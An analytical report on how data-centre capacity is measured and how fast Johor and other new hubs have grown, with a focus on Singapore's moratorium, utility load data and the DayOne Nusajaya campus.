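# How fast Johor, the Gulf states and other new hubs have added data-centre capacity, and how well outsiders could see it

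## What is data-centre capacity, and how is its growth measured?

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings on one site, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies use data centres to store files, run websites and cloud services and, increasingly, train and run AI systems. For a long time, most large sites were in a few established markets such as Northern Virginia, London, Frankfurt and Singapore. Since about 2020, several places that had little data-centre industry before have begun to host sites of hundreds of megawatts each, comparable to a city's electricity demand.

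The main new hubs are Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Blazheska (2025), in *Data Centres Are Now the World's Most Competitive Infrastructure*, also lists Batam in Indonesia and Bangkok among the growing markets. The speed of this growth matters to power planners because a data centre can be built in under two years, while the grid behind it takes ten, according to Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Turning Data Center Growth into an Energy Transition Opportunity* (2026). Data centres took a record 9.3% of Malaysia's electricity in the second week of August 2026, and officials there see a gap of 9 gigawatts (GW) in gas-fired capacity to fill by 2032, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Officials who control exports of advanced chips need to know whether a site that orders chips can run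 them, and for whom it would do so. This is a current concern in Malaysia, which AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, describes as a neutral destination for both American and Chinese investment. Anyone monitoring large-scale AI computing, for instance to check that countries were keeping to an agreed limit, would have to find the sites first and then estimate how much computing each can do.

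### The parts of a site

The computers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall, and rows of racks fill rooms called data halls. A rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Practically all of that electricity turns into heat. In an AI data centre, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a water circuit, which carries it out of the hall. Two common ways to release the heat outside are cooling towers, which evaporate water, and air-cooled chillers, which blow air across refrigerator coils.

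Power normally comes from the grid through a substation, which lowers the voltage. Some sites also have their own gas-fired plant, either so they can start operating before the grid connection is ready or to supplement it. Backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the main supply fails. Much of this equipment has to stand outdoors, so satellites can often photograph it.

A data centre's capacity is measured in megawatts (MW). GRESB, which publishes sustainability standards for property, defines it as the largest computing load that the centre's power distribution and cooling can handle at the promised level of service. DC Byte's *Glossary* (2024), from a London firm that counts data-centre capacity around the world, likewise excludes electricity that could power more servers if the air conditioning could not keep them from overheating. Floor area is a poor measure of size because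 two halls of equal area can differ tenfold in the power they draw. Counting servers is not much better, because operators replace them every few years while the electrical and cooling equipment stays in place.

Megawatts are only a rough guide to computing capacity. To compare sites that hold different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. According to Epoch AI's late-2026 estimates, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW for its computers and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW but the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. Amazon fills its sites with chips of its own design, which deliver about a third less computing per megawatt than those at Abilene, by these figures.

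### One site, four figures in megawatts

Most confusion about the size of a data centre comes from mixing up quantities that share a unit.

- **IT power** is the electrical power available to the computing equipment itself, leaving out cooling and other overheads.
- **Load** is the power that the data centre actually draws from the grid at a given moment, cooling included.
- **Maximum demand** is the most power that the utility has agreed to supply to the site.
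- **Power usage effectiveness (PUE)** links the first two. It is the site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead at all.

PUE is usually averaged over a period such as a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses peak PUE, which is total power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than the average because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a site. The 1.4 figure is close to the average PUE of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports for data centres of 30 MW and more. Google's data centres average 1.09.

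A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 needs 100 × 1.4 = 140 MW when every server is running at full load. The AI chips would use only about 57 MW of this, based on Epoch AI's ratios for a current Nvidia system. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and losses. The owner might sign a supply agreement for 160 MW, to leave a margin or room for another hall. W.Media's *TM Nxera secures 280MW power from TNB for Johor data center* (2026) describes a similar real case, a 280 MW agreement for a campus of "more than 200MW". If that second number is IT power, the agreement covers just under 1.4 times as much.

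In its first year the site may draw far less than any of these numbers, because halls open one after another, customers move in gradually, and servers sit idle some of the time. The best measurements come from Texas. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, uses meter readings from 54 sites on the state's main grid to compare each site's daily peak with the connection that the grid operator or local utility had authorised. Among the sites with the longest records, the average ratio stayed around 20% for the first 1,000 days and reached 30% only after five and a half years. A site's highest peak to date levelled off, on average, at 40–50% of the authorised connection after two years. At those ratios, the invented site, with its 160 MW agreement, would have a typical daily peak of about 32 MW in the first year and an eventual record of 64 to 80 MW.

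These percentages probably understate how quickly a new AI site fills up. The sites behind them had been operating for at least four and a half years by August 2025, so they opened before the AI boom, and 13 of the 54 in the full sample mine cryptocurrency. A company that has just bought tens of thousands of AI chips has a strong reason to switch them on. Epoch AI estimates that the AI data centres it covers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would be 84 to 112 MW for the example site once all its halls are full. Epoch AI also measures use as a share of the power a site can use, whereas the Texas study measures it as a share of the power it has been promised from the grid.

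The choice of divisor matters just as much in Malaysia. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) cites official figures showing that the country's data centres drew 603 MW in June 2025, or 47% of the 1,276 MW they had declared as their maximum demand. *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (The Star, 2026) reports that they drew 1.05 GW by the first quarter of 2026, when the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), had 36 data-centre projects with a combined maximum demand of 4.5 GW. Dividing by that larger total gives only 23%, even though the load had more than doubled in a year.

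The supply contracts are the likely explanation. Under a Malaysian supply agreement, the operator declares its demand year by year as the site fills, according to W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026). The 1,276 MW therefore appears to be the total that operators had declared for that stage, and the 4.5 GW the maximum they may eventually reach. The same agreements require operators to use 85% of the demand they ask for during the first four years, or pay RM8.50 a month for each kilowatt of shortfall. A 10 MW shortfall would cost RM85,000 a month.

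### From announcement to running hall

A single site can be listed at four different sizes even when nobody disputes the facts. Across a whole market, much of the capacity that people count also does not exist yet. DC Byte sorts capacity into four stages, all measured in megawatts of IT power.

Live capacity is in halls that are fitted out and able to run, whether or not a customer has rented them. Capacity under construction is in halls where contractors are installing the mechanical and electrical plant. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, and it leaves unclear how to classify a building whose walls are still going up. Committed capacity has land, power and permits but no fit-out yet. It may be an empty shell, which DC Byte says normally takes three to six months to equip, or a scheme where work has not started, which might take one to two years. DC Byte also counts some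 schemes as committed because of the developer's track record. Early-stage capacity is capacity that developers have announced, or that the market merely expects, but that has not secured all the land, power and permits it needs.

The last three stages make up the pipeline. DC Byte calls live, under-construction and committed capacity together "qualified capacity", and all four stages add up to total supply. The table applies the scheme to an invented market and to the figures for Johor and Singapore in DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025).

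| IT power, MW | Invented market | Johor, January 2025 | Singapore, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 200 | 397 | 1,072 |
| Under construction | 100 | 206 | 22 |
| Committed | 500 | 876 | 335 |
| Early stage | 1,200 | 2,302 | 88 |
| Qualified (first three rows) | 800 | 1,479 | 1,429 |
| Total supply | 2,000 | 3,782 | 1,517 |

A local official could call the invented market a 2,000 MW hub, a banker could call it 800 MW and an engineer 200 MW, and all three would be correct. Johor's size relative to Singapore also depends on the measure. At the start of 2025 Johor had a little over a third of Singapore's live capacity, about the same qualified capacity and two and a half times the total supply. A headline that Johor had overtaken Singapore was therefore right for total supply but badly wrong for live capacity. Other trackers give different totals for Johor.

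Even careful publications sometimes mix different measures of capacity. AMRO writes that more than half of Johor's data centres are larger than 100 MW, but it also counts 12 existing sites there with a combined 397 MW. More than half of 12 is at least seven sites, which would total more than 700 MW. AMRO's statement about size presumably refers to what the campuses will reach if they are completed.

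The early-stage row is the least reliable. Such projects often never get built, as Data Centre Solutions notes in reporting DC Byte's figures for Australia, and forecasts that include them come out too high. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the same problem in Texas, where developers request far more grid connections than they use.

### Measuring speed

The simplest measure of growth is megawatts added per year, which is the increase in live capacity between two dates divided by the number of years between them. It shows how much a place can build, and it is the number power planners need.

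The second measure is doubling time, the time capacity would take to double if it kept growing at the same proportional rate:

doubling time = years elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln (later capacity ÷ earlier capacity)

Suppose a new hub goes from 50 MW to 200 MW of live capacity in three years. It has grown by 300%, adding 50 MW a year. Its capacity has doubled twice, so its doubling time is 3 × ln 2 ÷ ln (200 ÷ 50) = 1.5 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Over the same three years, an established market goes from 1,000 MW to 1,300 MW. It has grown by 30%, and its doubling time is almost eight years, but it has added 100 MW a year, twice as much as the new hub.

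Most of that contrast comes from a small starting base, and the smaller the base, the less the percentage means. Suppose a hub has 200 MW today, but poor records leave it unclear whether it had 2 MW or 10 MW four years ago. Its growth over the period is then 9,900% or 1,900%, and its doubling time is about seven or eleven months. The average capacity added per year hardly changes (49.5 MW or 47.5 MW). Johor's situation is close to this, as AMRO puts its capacity at "almost zero in 2020". If the base is exactly zero, neither the percentage nor the doubling time can be calculated.

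Doubling time also assumes smooth growth, but data-centre capacity is added in large steps. A place with 20 MW that opens a 60 MW building quadruples its capacity at once, and may then add nothing for a year. Both measures require capacity to be counted at the same stage on both dates. Comparing last year's live capacity in the invented market with this year's total supply would show tenfold growth even if no new hall had opened.

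The third measure tracks a single site rather than a market, and counts the months from land clearing to operation. Satellite images can usually show when work started, but the end is harder to date because large sites open in stages. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would start its first phase in March 2026 and be fully operational in September 2027. The measured build time would therefore differ by 18 months depending on which date counted as the end. Build time also depends on a site's size. Among the American sites Epoch AI was then tracking, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though some of the dates were projections.

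Counting from land clearing also leaves out the time spent on planning and permits. Developers in Texas told Rosenberg and colleagues that this stage took four to six years, while construction took 1.5 to 2.5. If a government cuts that stage to a few months, its sites will open years earlier, but the count from land clearing won't change.

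## How far did Singapore's moratorium push demand into Johor?

Johor had almost no data centres in 2020 and more than 1,000 MW of live capacity by mid-2026. The usual explanation is that Singapore, across a narrow strait, stopped approving new sites in 2019 and the demand moved to Johor. Analysys Mason, a consultancy, makes roughly this claim, writing that the moratorium "created the conditions for 3 years of rapid growth" in Johor. Most other accounts are more cautious. Kelly (2024), writing for the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, lists spillover from Singapore as one of several causes, and AMRO writes only that the ban "helped boost" investment.

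### How Singapore stopped and restarted approvals

Singapore's government approved 14 data centres with 768 MW of IT power on state-owned industrial land in the five years to early 2021, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years. Chan (2021), then trade minister, gave these figures in *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*, an answer to a parliamentary question, and cited the rapid increase as the reason for the pause.

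Data centres' electricity use was rising too, from 2.75 terawatt-hours in 2019 (5.3% of Singapore's electricity) to 3.40 terawatt-hours in 2020 (about 7%), according to a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Communications and Information, MCI (2021). Their average load therefore rose from about 310 MW to 390 MW, and sites that already had approval were going to push it higher. Singapore burns natural gas for nearly all its power, so more data centres meant more carbon emissions. The ministry later said in MCI (2024) that it used the "three-year pause" to study how the industry could grow within the country's climate commitments.

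The government needed no new law for the moratorium because it was the landlord. It stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped allowing new ones on state land that companies already occupied. It told the industry in 2019, though a member of parliament was still asking in February 2021 whether any moratorium existed. Companies could still build sites that were already authorised (DatacenterDynamics, *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*), so new halls kept opening during the pause.

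In January 2022 the next trade minister, Gan (2022), said in *Written reply to PQ on data centres* that the review was complete and that Singapore would be "more selective". Companies now had to compete for a fixed amount of capacity. The first competition, a pilot, opened in July 2022 and drew more than 20 proposals. A year later the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four winners, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre*. They were Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Analysts had expected only 60 MW, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*.

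IMDA's *Call for Application* confirms that all four awards are now final, but building has been slow. Equinix expects to open its 20 MW site in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Equinix to build 6th data centre in Singapore with 348M investment* (2024). That is about four and a half years after the competition began.

In a May 2024 roadmap, the government promised at least 300 MW more over the next few years, plus 200 MW for operators that use green energy, as EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third* describes. A second competition, for at least 200 MW, opened in December 2025, according to EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). It again drew more than 20 proposals. In August 2026 Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres provisionally received 50 MW each, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals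 Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). All four must build on Jurong Island, an industrial island where the government has reserved land for up to 700 MW, and must power at least half of their capacity from green sources such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen.

The agencies will not review the need for a third competition for another 18 to 24 months. The renamed communications ministry told parliament in March that Singapore has no fixed upper limit on capacity (MDDI, 2026). When a member asked in September whether it would raise the 300 MW baseline, the ministry promised only "measured" growth, through new sites or upgrades to old ones (MDDI, 2026).

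The two competitions have together released 280 MW in the four years since the pause ended. Johor brought about 215 MW into operation in the first half of 2026 alone, judging by the growth rate in *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (Foo, 2026), another Cushman & Wakefield release.

### Did Singapore's capacity really stay flat?

Market trackers show very little recent growth in Singapore's data-centre capacity. Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific Data Centre H1 2024 Update* (2024) lists 985 MW in operation in mid-2024, and DC Byte counted 1,072 MW live in January 2025. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026) gives 1,110 MW for 2025 and forecasts 1,126 MW for 2026 and 1,154 MW for 2027. Some of the early rise may be due to differences in how the firms count capacity. CBRE estimates slightly faster growth, around 6–8%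 in Singapore and Hong Kong in 2025, according to PRC Magazine's *APAC Data Centre Investment Hits Record US$11.6 Billion*.

By contrast, the government's own totals rose by about 400 MW in the earlier years, from about 1,000 MW in 2021, the figure Gan gave, to 1.4 GW by May 2024. In February 2026, MDDI (2026) still gave the total only as "exceeds 1.4 gigawatts". Cushman & Wakefield leaves out data centres that companies run for their own use, which could explain why its total is lower than the government's, but not why the government's total rose. Officials may have changed what they count, but 768 MW was approved shortly before or around the start of the pause, so much of the increase could quite plausibly be real.

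If so, Singapore kept adding data-centre capacity for several years after it stopped approving sites, and only later ran out of approved projects. A company that needed a data hall in 2021 could perhaps still find one there, but a company planning for 2024 could see that it probably wouldn't.

By then there was little space left to rent. *Singapore's Data Centre Market to Surpass 1GW Milestone by 2024* (Rad, 2023) reported that Singapore had the lowest vacancy rate in the region. By mid-2024, Cushman & Wakefield put vacancy at 1% for colocation space, which data-centre operators rent out to other companies. *Over 90% colo capacity being built in Singapore taken up* (w.media, 2025) cited Knight Frank figures showing that in the first half of 2025, customers had already leased 90% of the colocation capacity under construction and Singapore was the most expensive colocation market in Asia Pacific.

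### What can move across the strait

The distance between Singapore and Johor is a small obstacle. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 60 km cable adds 0.6 milliseconds to a round trip, which nobody watching a video would notice. Training an AI model is even less sensitive to the delay, because most of the traffic runs between chips on the same site.

Regulation keeps some work in Singapore, but most of the work that stays does so for other reasons. DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle*, a 2025 report on Singapore, Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands, lists financial services, high-security cloud services and workloads that depend on connections to many networks among the work that stays. Those networks already connect in Singapore's data centres, and they would remain there if a customer moved its servers. DC Byte expects energy-intensive AI training to keep moving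 out.

Johor also depends on Singapore's international connections. Singapore has many undersea cables, and AMRO argues that Johor's operators can reach them with little delay and at limited cost. The operators can also call on Singapore's technicians for urgent support. Batam, the Indonesian island on Singapore's other side, has to reach Singapore by undersea cable. One system already links Singapore, Batam and neighbouring Bintan. Cushman & Wakefield describes a second, the 100 km Insica cable to Batam, which its owners planned to open in late 2026.

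Most of the first companies to build in Johor were not the ones that dominated Singapore. According to DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor*, whose figures run to 2023, Bridge Data Centres had 69% of Johor's live capacity and GDS, a Chinese operator, had 23%. Cushman & Wakefield names seven colocation operators with almost 70% of Singapore's capacity between them. Only one of the seven, Keppel, appears in DC Byte's list for Johor, with 4%. GDS had no running site in Singapore at that point. EDB's *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center* reports that GDS's international business, now called DayOne, later started building there with capacity from the pilot.

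The tenants are better evidence of spillover. DC Byte's timeline for Johor lists ByteDance and Sea, a Singapore-based internet company, among the early arrivals. In 2021 Chan had named Sea as a company that ran its regional business from Singapore and had data centres there, so its move into a Johor site is one of the clearest cases of spillover. Microsoft was buying large plots in Johor by mid-2024.

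Since then the two markets have shared many more operators. All five companies behind the winning pilot bids in Singapore also have sites, land or leased space in Johor. EDB listed links to offshore data centres among the strengths of those bids. Nxera, the data-centre arm of the telecoms company Singtel, recently opened a site in Singapore and is adding capacity in Johor and Batam in the second half of 2026, according to JTC's *Nxera opens multi-tenanted data centre*.

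### Was the moratorium the cause?

Johor grew fastest after Singapore's pause ended in 2022, but this is probably weak evidence against the moratorium's influence, because the shortage in Singapore continued. Singapore released no new capacity until the 80 MW of July 2023, and then nothing more until August 2026. A large site also takes a year or two to build, so a company that gave up on Singapore in 2021 would have added to Johor's live capacity in 2023 at the earliest.

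The growth of AI is a more serious rival explanation. Customers took up 260 MW in Johor in the first half of 2025, with social media accounting for 61% and AI for the rest, according to Knight Frank figures reported by TechNode Global. The social media share, about 160 MW, could well be demand that Singapore would once have housed, since ByteDance bid for capacity there. The AI share is less likely to be, because AI campuses are often too large for Singapore. Johor's campuses typically reach 200 to 300 MW, according to DC Byte, while the sites Singapore approved just before the pause averaged 55 MW.

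AI demand alone can't explain why so much of the growth happened in Johor, though, because demand for AI and cloud computing rose across the region. By Cushman & Wakefield's counts, Johor added 879 MW of operational capacity between mid-2024 and mid-2026, while Mumbai added 218 MW and Sydney 147 MW. Something specific to Johor must have mattered, whether that was Singapore's shortage or Johor's own land, power and permits.

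Spillover from Singapore is difficult to separate from Chinese companies' need for capacity abroad. GDS and ByteDance both came to Johor early, and they might have expanded into a neutral country such as Malaysia whatever Singapore did. But both also wanted capacity in Singapore and won a little of it, so their capacity in Johor can be both spillover and Chinese expansion.

Batam is the best available test of whether a shortage in Singapore was enough on its own to draw data centres to a nearby site. It is about as close to Singapore as Johor is, and companies held back by the moratorium could have gone to either. In mid-2025 Batam had 8 MW of live capacity, against 487 MW in Johor, according to DC Byte. Cushman & Wakefield thinks operators in Indonesia prefer Jakarta because its infrastructure is more advanced. AMRO says investors in Indonesia face a complex set of approvals and delays in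 getting tax exemptions, whereas Malaysia has a more systematic framework.

Batam's slow start shows that the moratorium was not enough to turn every nearby place with land into a hub. The moratorium could still have pushed a lot of demand into Johor, since companies leaving Singapore could choose between Batam and Johor and mostly chose Johor.

### How much of the growth can it explain?

Singapore's past approvals give a rough estimate of how much demand it turned away. This estimate assumes that without the moratorium Singapore would have kept approving sites at a steady rate from the start of 2019 to mid-2024, and that all the capacity beyond the 80 MW it did award went to Johor. The period ends in mid-2024 because most sites approved later would not have opened by mid-2026. The table compares the result with the 1,110 MW that Cushman & Wakefield counted as operational in Johor in mid-2026.

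| Assumed rate of approvals in Singapore | Demand turned away | Share of Johor's operational capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 61 MW a year (307 MW over five years) | 258 MW | 23% |
| 154 MW a year (768 MW over five years) | 765 MW | 69% |
| 219 MW a year (768 MW over three and a half years) | 1,127 MW | 102% |

Chan's five-year period includes part of the pause, which the last row accounts for. If nearly all of the 768 MW was approved before mid-2019, the approval rate just before the pause was closer to 219 MW a year.

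The spillover probably doesn't account for all of Johor's live capacity, though in principle it could. Another 1,100 MW in Singapore would have roughly doubled its data-centre industry and, at the same level of use, the industry's 7% share of the country's electricity. Limits on land, power and carbon would have slowed approvals even without the moratorium. Some of the demand that Singapore turned away also went elsewhere or disappeared. A quarter to a half of Johor's live capacity seems a reasonable guess for the effect of the moratorium and the rationing that followed, though the evidence is too thin to rule out somewhat more or less.

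Displaced demand's share was probably higher at the start. Johor had only 397 MW live in January 2025, well below the 765 MW in the table's middle row, so displaced demand could have filled nearly all of it. Those first projects may also have made later ones easier, since DC Byte reports that phased construction in Johor has helped a local supply chain grow. The table doesn't include this indirect effect.

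The moratorium explains much less of what companies plan to build next. Cushman & Wakefield puts Johor's operational capacity and pipeline at about 4.2 GW in total, and 765 MW is only 18% of that. Sum Chun Kit of the property firm JLL Malaysia likewise said that Johor "has clearly grown beyond just being a spillover market", as quoted in TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*. Sum covers data-centre deals in Malaysia, so JLL has a commercial interest in the market's reputation, but DC Byte reached the same conclusion in 2025. AMRO also doubts that Singapore's new approvals will draw the largest cloud companies away from Johor, because the sustainability conditions may make economic sense for some smaller operators but less sense for companies that build on a large scale.

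## How fast has Johor's capacity grown?

Johor's live capacity rose from 94 MW around the end of 2023 to 1,110 MW in mid-2026, by Cushman & Wakefield's count, almost a twelvefold increase in two and a half years. The percentage growth rate has fallen since 2024, mostly because the base is now much larger, but Johor still roughly doubled its capacity in the year to mid-2026. Electricity use by Malaysian data centres rose about as fast, so customers are probably using much of the new capacity.

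### Live capacity since 2023

Market trackers count different things, so every figure in the table below comes from Cushman & Wakefield. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) gives the firm's definitions. Cushman & Wakefield counts capacity as under construction once work has started on the site and the operator has announced an opening date, which is a looser definition than DC Byte's. It counts capacity as planned once an operator has committed to it and announced it, whether or not work has started.

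| IT power in Johor, MW | Live | Added in the previous six months | Under construction | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 94 | – | – | – |
| Mid-2024 | 231 | 137 | 434 | 1,232 |
| End of 2024 | 401 | 170 | about 226 | about 822 |
| Mid-2025 | about 561 | 160 | 422 | 1,324 |
| End of 2025 | 897 | about 336 | 315 | 2,099 |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 | 213 | 602 | 2,486 |

The first and last rows come from Yaacob, and the mid-2024 row comes from Cushman & Wakefield's half-yearly report. *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Hits Record 19.4GW in 2025* (Phua, 2026) gives live capacity for the end of 2024 and all the figures for the end of 2025. The other figures are either taken directly from *APAC Data Centre Pipeline Grew 16% in H1 on AI-Driven Demand* (Caillavet, 2025) or worked back from the percentage increases it reports.

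The first row's date is inferred, because Yaacob gives the 94 MW only for "2023". National figures suggest that the 94 MW is an end-of-year figure. Kelly (2024), in *Malaysia the fastest growing data centre market in Asia Pacific*, reports 349 MW for the whole country in mid-2024, up 80% in six months, which implies about 194 MW at the end of 2023. If 94 MW of that was in Johor, the rest of Malaysia had about 100 MW, close to the 118 MW it had six months later.

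On that dating, Johor added 1,016 MW in two and a half years, or about 406 MW a year. Its doubling time was 2.5 × ln 2 ÷ ln (1,110 ÷ 94) = 0.70 years, or a little over eight months. If the 94 MW refers to mid-2023 instead, the rate falls to about 340 MW a year and the doubling time rises to ten months. Mistakenly starting from the national figure of 194 MW would give 366 MW a year over two and a half years and a doubling time of twelve months.

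Measured from mid-2024, which avoids the uncertain date, Johor's capacity grew by 440 MW a year and doubled in a little under eleven months. In the latest year it grew by about 549 MW and took twelve months to double.

Johor's live capacity rose nearly twelvefold, while the pace of building rose by perhaps 80%. Johor added between 137 and 170 MW in each of the first three half-years, then 336 MW and 213 MW in the next two. The industry seems to have learned to build quickly early on and sped up somewhat since, rather than doubling its output every year.

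Another doubling by mid-2027 seems unlikely. It would take 1,110 MW of new capacity in twelve months, and only 602 MW was under construction in mid-2026. Some projects that had not started by then could still open in time, since builders in Johor can finish in under a year. But even Cushman & Wakefield expects Malaysia as a whole to pass 2,000 MW only by 2028, according to Foo.

The 602 MW is probably a fair guide to how much capacity will open, but it is less reliable for predicting when. In mid-2024 Cushman & Wakefield listed about 350 MW of significant projects under construction in Johor and due to open that year. Johor added only 170 MW in the second half of 2024, so at most about half of the listed capacity opened on time. By mid-2025 additions since mid-2024 had reached 330 MW, which suggests a typical delay of around six months.

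Planned capacity is less dependable. It fell by about 410 MW in the second half of 2024, far more than could have moved into construction, since capacity under construction also fell. Either developers dropped some projects or the firm stopped counting them. At the past year's pace, Johor would need about 13 months to finish what is under construction and another four and a half years to build everything now planned.

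By this count, Johor's live capacity probably overtook Singapore's in the first half of 2026. Singapore had 1,043 MW live at the end of 2025 and only 20 MW under construction. Knight Frank also gives Johor 1,110 MW but puts Singapore just ahead at 1,118 MW, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Johor leads Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026). The Singapore government's total is over 1,400 MW, which would put Johor well behind.

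### What the electricity figures add

A tracker can count a data hall as live before any customer switches on a server. TNB, which supplies electricity to Peninsular Malaysia, knows how much power its data-centre customers draw. But its figures cover all these customers, including those around Kuala Lumpur, so they can't show Johor's load separately.

| Date | Data-centre load, MW |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 485 |
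| June 2025 | 603 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | about 850 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,054 |

The March 2025 and latest figures come from Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*, and the June figure is the official one Choy cited. The late-2025 figure is calculated from The Star's report that the load rose 24% from that quarter to the next.

Data-centre load in a utility's records grew by 569 MW in the year to March 2026, with a doubling time of a little under eleven months. Over the same year, Johor's live capacity grew from about 480 MW to 1,000 MW, taking the midpoints between Cushman & Wakefield's counts, with a doubling time of about eleven months. Those counts come from surveys of sites, so the similar growth rates are good evidence that Johor's growth is real, though part of the extra load must have come from other states.

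The figures also put a rough ceiling on how much of Johor's capacity was in use. With a PUE of 1.4, a load of 1,054 MW would mean that computing equipment across the peninsula was using about 750 MW. That would be only three-quarters of Johor's live capacity even if all the equipment were there, and the true share must be lower because Kuala Lumpur also has a sizeable industry. Yet customers had leased nearly all the capacity in Johor's colocation sites, where vacancy was 0.7% at the end of 2025. The gap between leased and used capacity probably comes from idle servers and leased halls that are still filling up.

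The load has probably risen further since March. Data centres took a 9.3% share in the second week of August, which would be roughly 1,500 MW if average demand that week was about three-quarters of the peninsular grid's April record of 21.5 GW. That would be an unusually large rise in five months, so officials may define the share differently from TNB's load figure.

### One campus, step by step

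DayOne, formerly part of GDS, has built one of Johor's largest campuses at Nusajaya. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) reconstructs its growth from company statements, satellite and drone images, and a model that estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Date | Step | IT power, MW | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Land clearing starts | 0 | Probably satellite images |
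| December 2024 | Buildings 1 and 2 running | 50 | Company statement |
| January 2026 | Buildings 3 to 6 running | 240 | The buildings look complete |
| April 2026 | Buildings 7 to 10 mostly complete, not yet running | 240 | Appearance of the buildings |
| October 2026 | Buildings 7 to 10 running | 473 | Projection from their state in April |

The 50 MW for the first two buildings is the most reliable of the power figures. DayOne reported that it had 120 MW in operation in Johor, of which these buildings provided 50 MW. The date they began operating is less certain, because Epoch AI took it from the earliest archived copy of the company's web page. They may have opened earlier, so 18 months from land clearing to first operation is an upper limit.

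DayOne's statements offer only a loose check on Epoch AI's estimate that buildings 1 to 6 had 240 MW in January 2026. DayOne reported 390 MW in service across Johor on 30 January, but that total includes three older buildings at Nusajaya, which Epoch AI leaves out, and a separate campus at Kempas. In December 2024, DayOne had 70 MW running outside buildings 1 and 2. If it had since added no capacity outside buildings 1 to 6, those six would have had 320 MW. If it had instead opened all 108 MW that Cushman & Wakefield listed as under construction at Kempas in mid-2024, they would have had as little as 212 MW. Epoch AI's estimate is towards the lower end of that range.

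The October increase is a forecast, although Epoch AI now lists the campus as operational at 473 MW. The latest satellite image Epoch AI lists is from 27 March. It allowed three months from April to finish the last four buildings and three more to bring them to full capacity. Almost half of the campus's stated IT power (233 MW) therefore depends on a construction schedule that Epoch AI inferred, and the delays of 2024 show that such schedules can easily slip in Johor.

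If the forecast is right, the campus went from bare land to 473 MW in 40 months, an average of about 140 MW a year. That is longer than the 9 to 11 months that Knight Frank gives as the build time in Johor, as reported in W.Media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up* (2025). Knight Frank's figure presumably refers to a single building or phase, while the campus opened in at least three stages. Prefabricated parts shorten the work on each building, but the land still takes time to prepare.

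One campus can also explain much of the unevenness in Johor's growth. Its buildings 3 to 6 added 190 MW. Epoch AI dates them by a January image in which they already looked finished, so they may well have opened in late 2025. Without them, Johor would have added about 146 MW in that half-year, close to its earlier pace. Buildings 7 to 10 should have a similar effect on the count for the end of 2026, because their 233 MW is more than the whole state added in the first half of the year.

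### Who runs the data centres, and for whom

DayOne and Bain Capital-backed Bridge Data Centres together held 58% of Johor's built capacity in mid-2025 and 41% of the capacity under construction, according to Knight Frank figures reported by W.Media. They held 92% of live capacity in 2023 by DC Byte's count, so the market has become less concentrated, though the two trackers may count capacity differently. W.Media says both companies use Chinese supply chains, which let them build faster and more cheaply for Chinese customers who want to move in quickly.

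DayOne seems to have supplied more than half of the growth in 2025. Its live capacity rose by 270 MW between December 2024 and January 2026, while Johor's total rose by 496 MW over almost the same period. DayOne's 390 MW was then about 43% of the state's live capacity. The company is still raising money to expand. Hsiao (2026), in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*, reports that seven banks lent it a further 15 billion ringgit (US$3.67 billion) in October.

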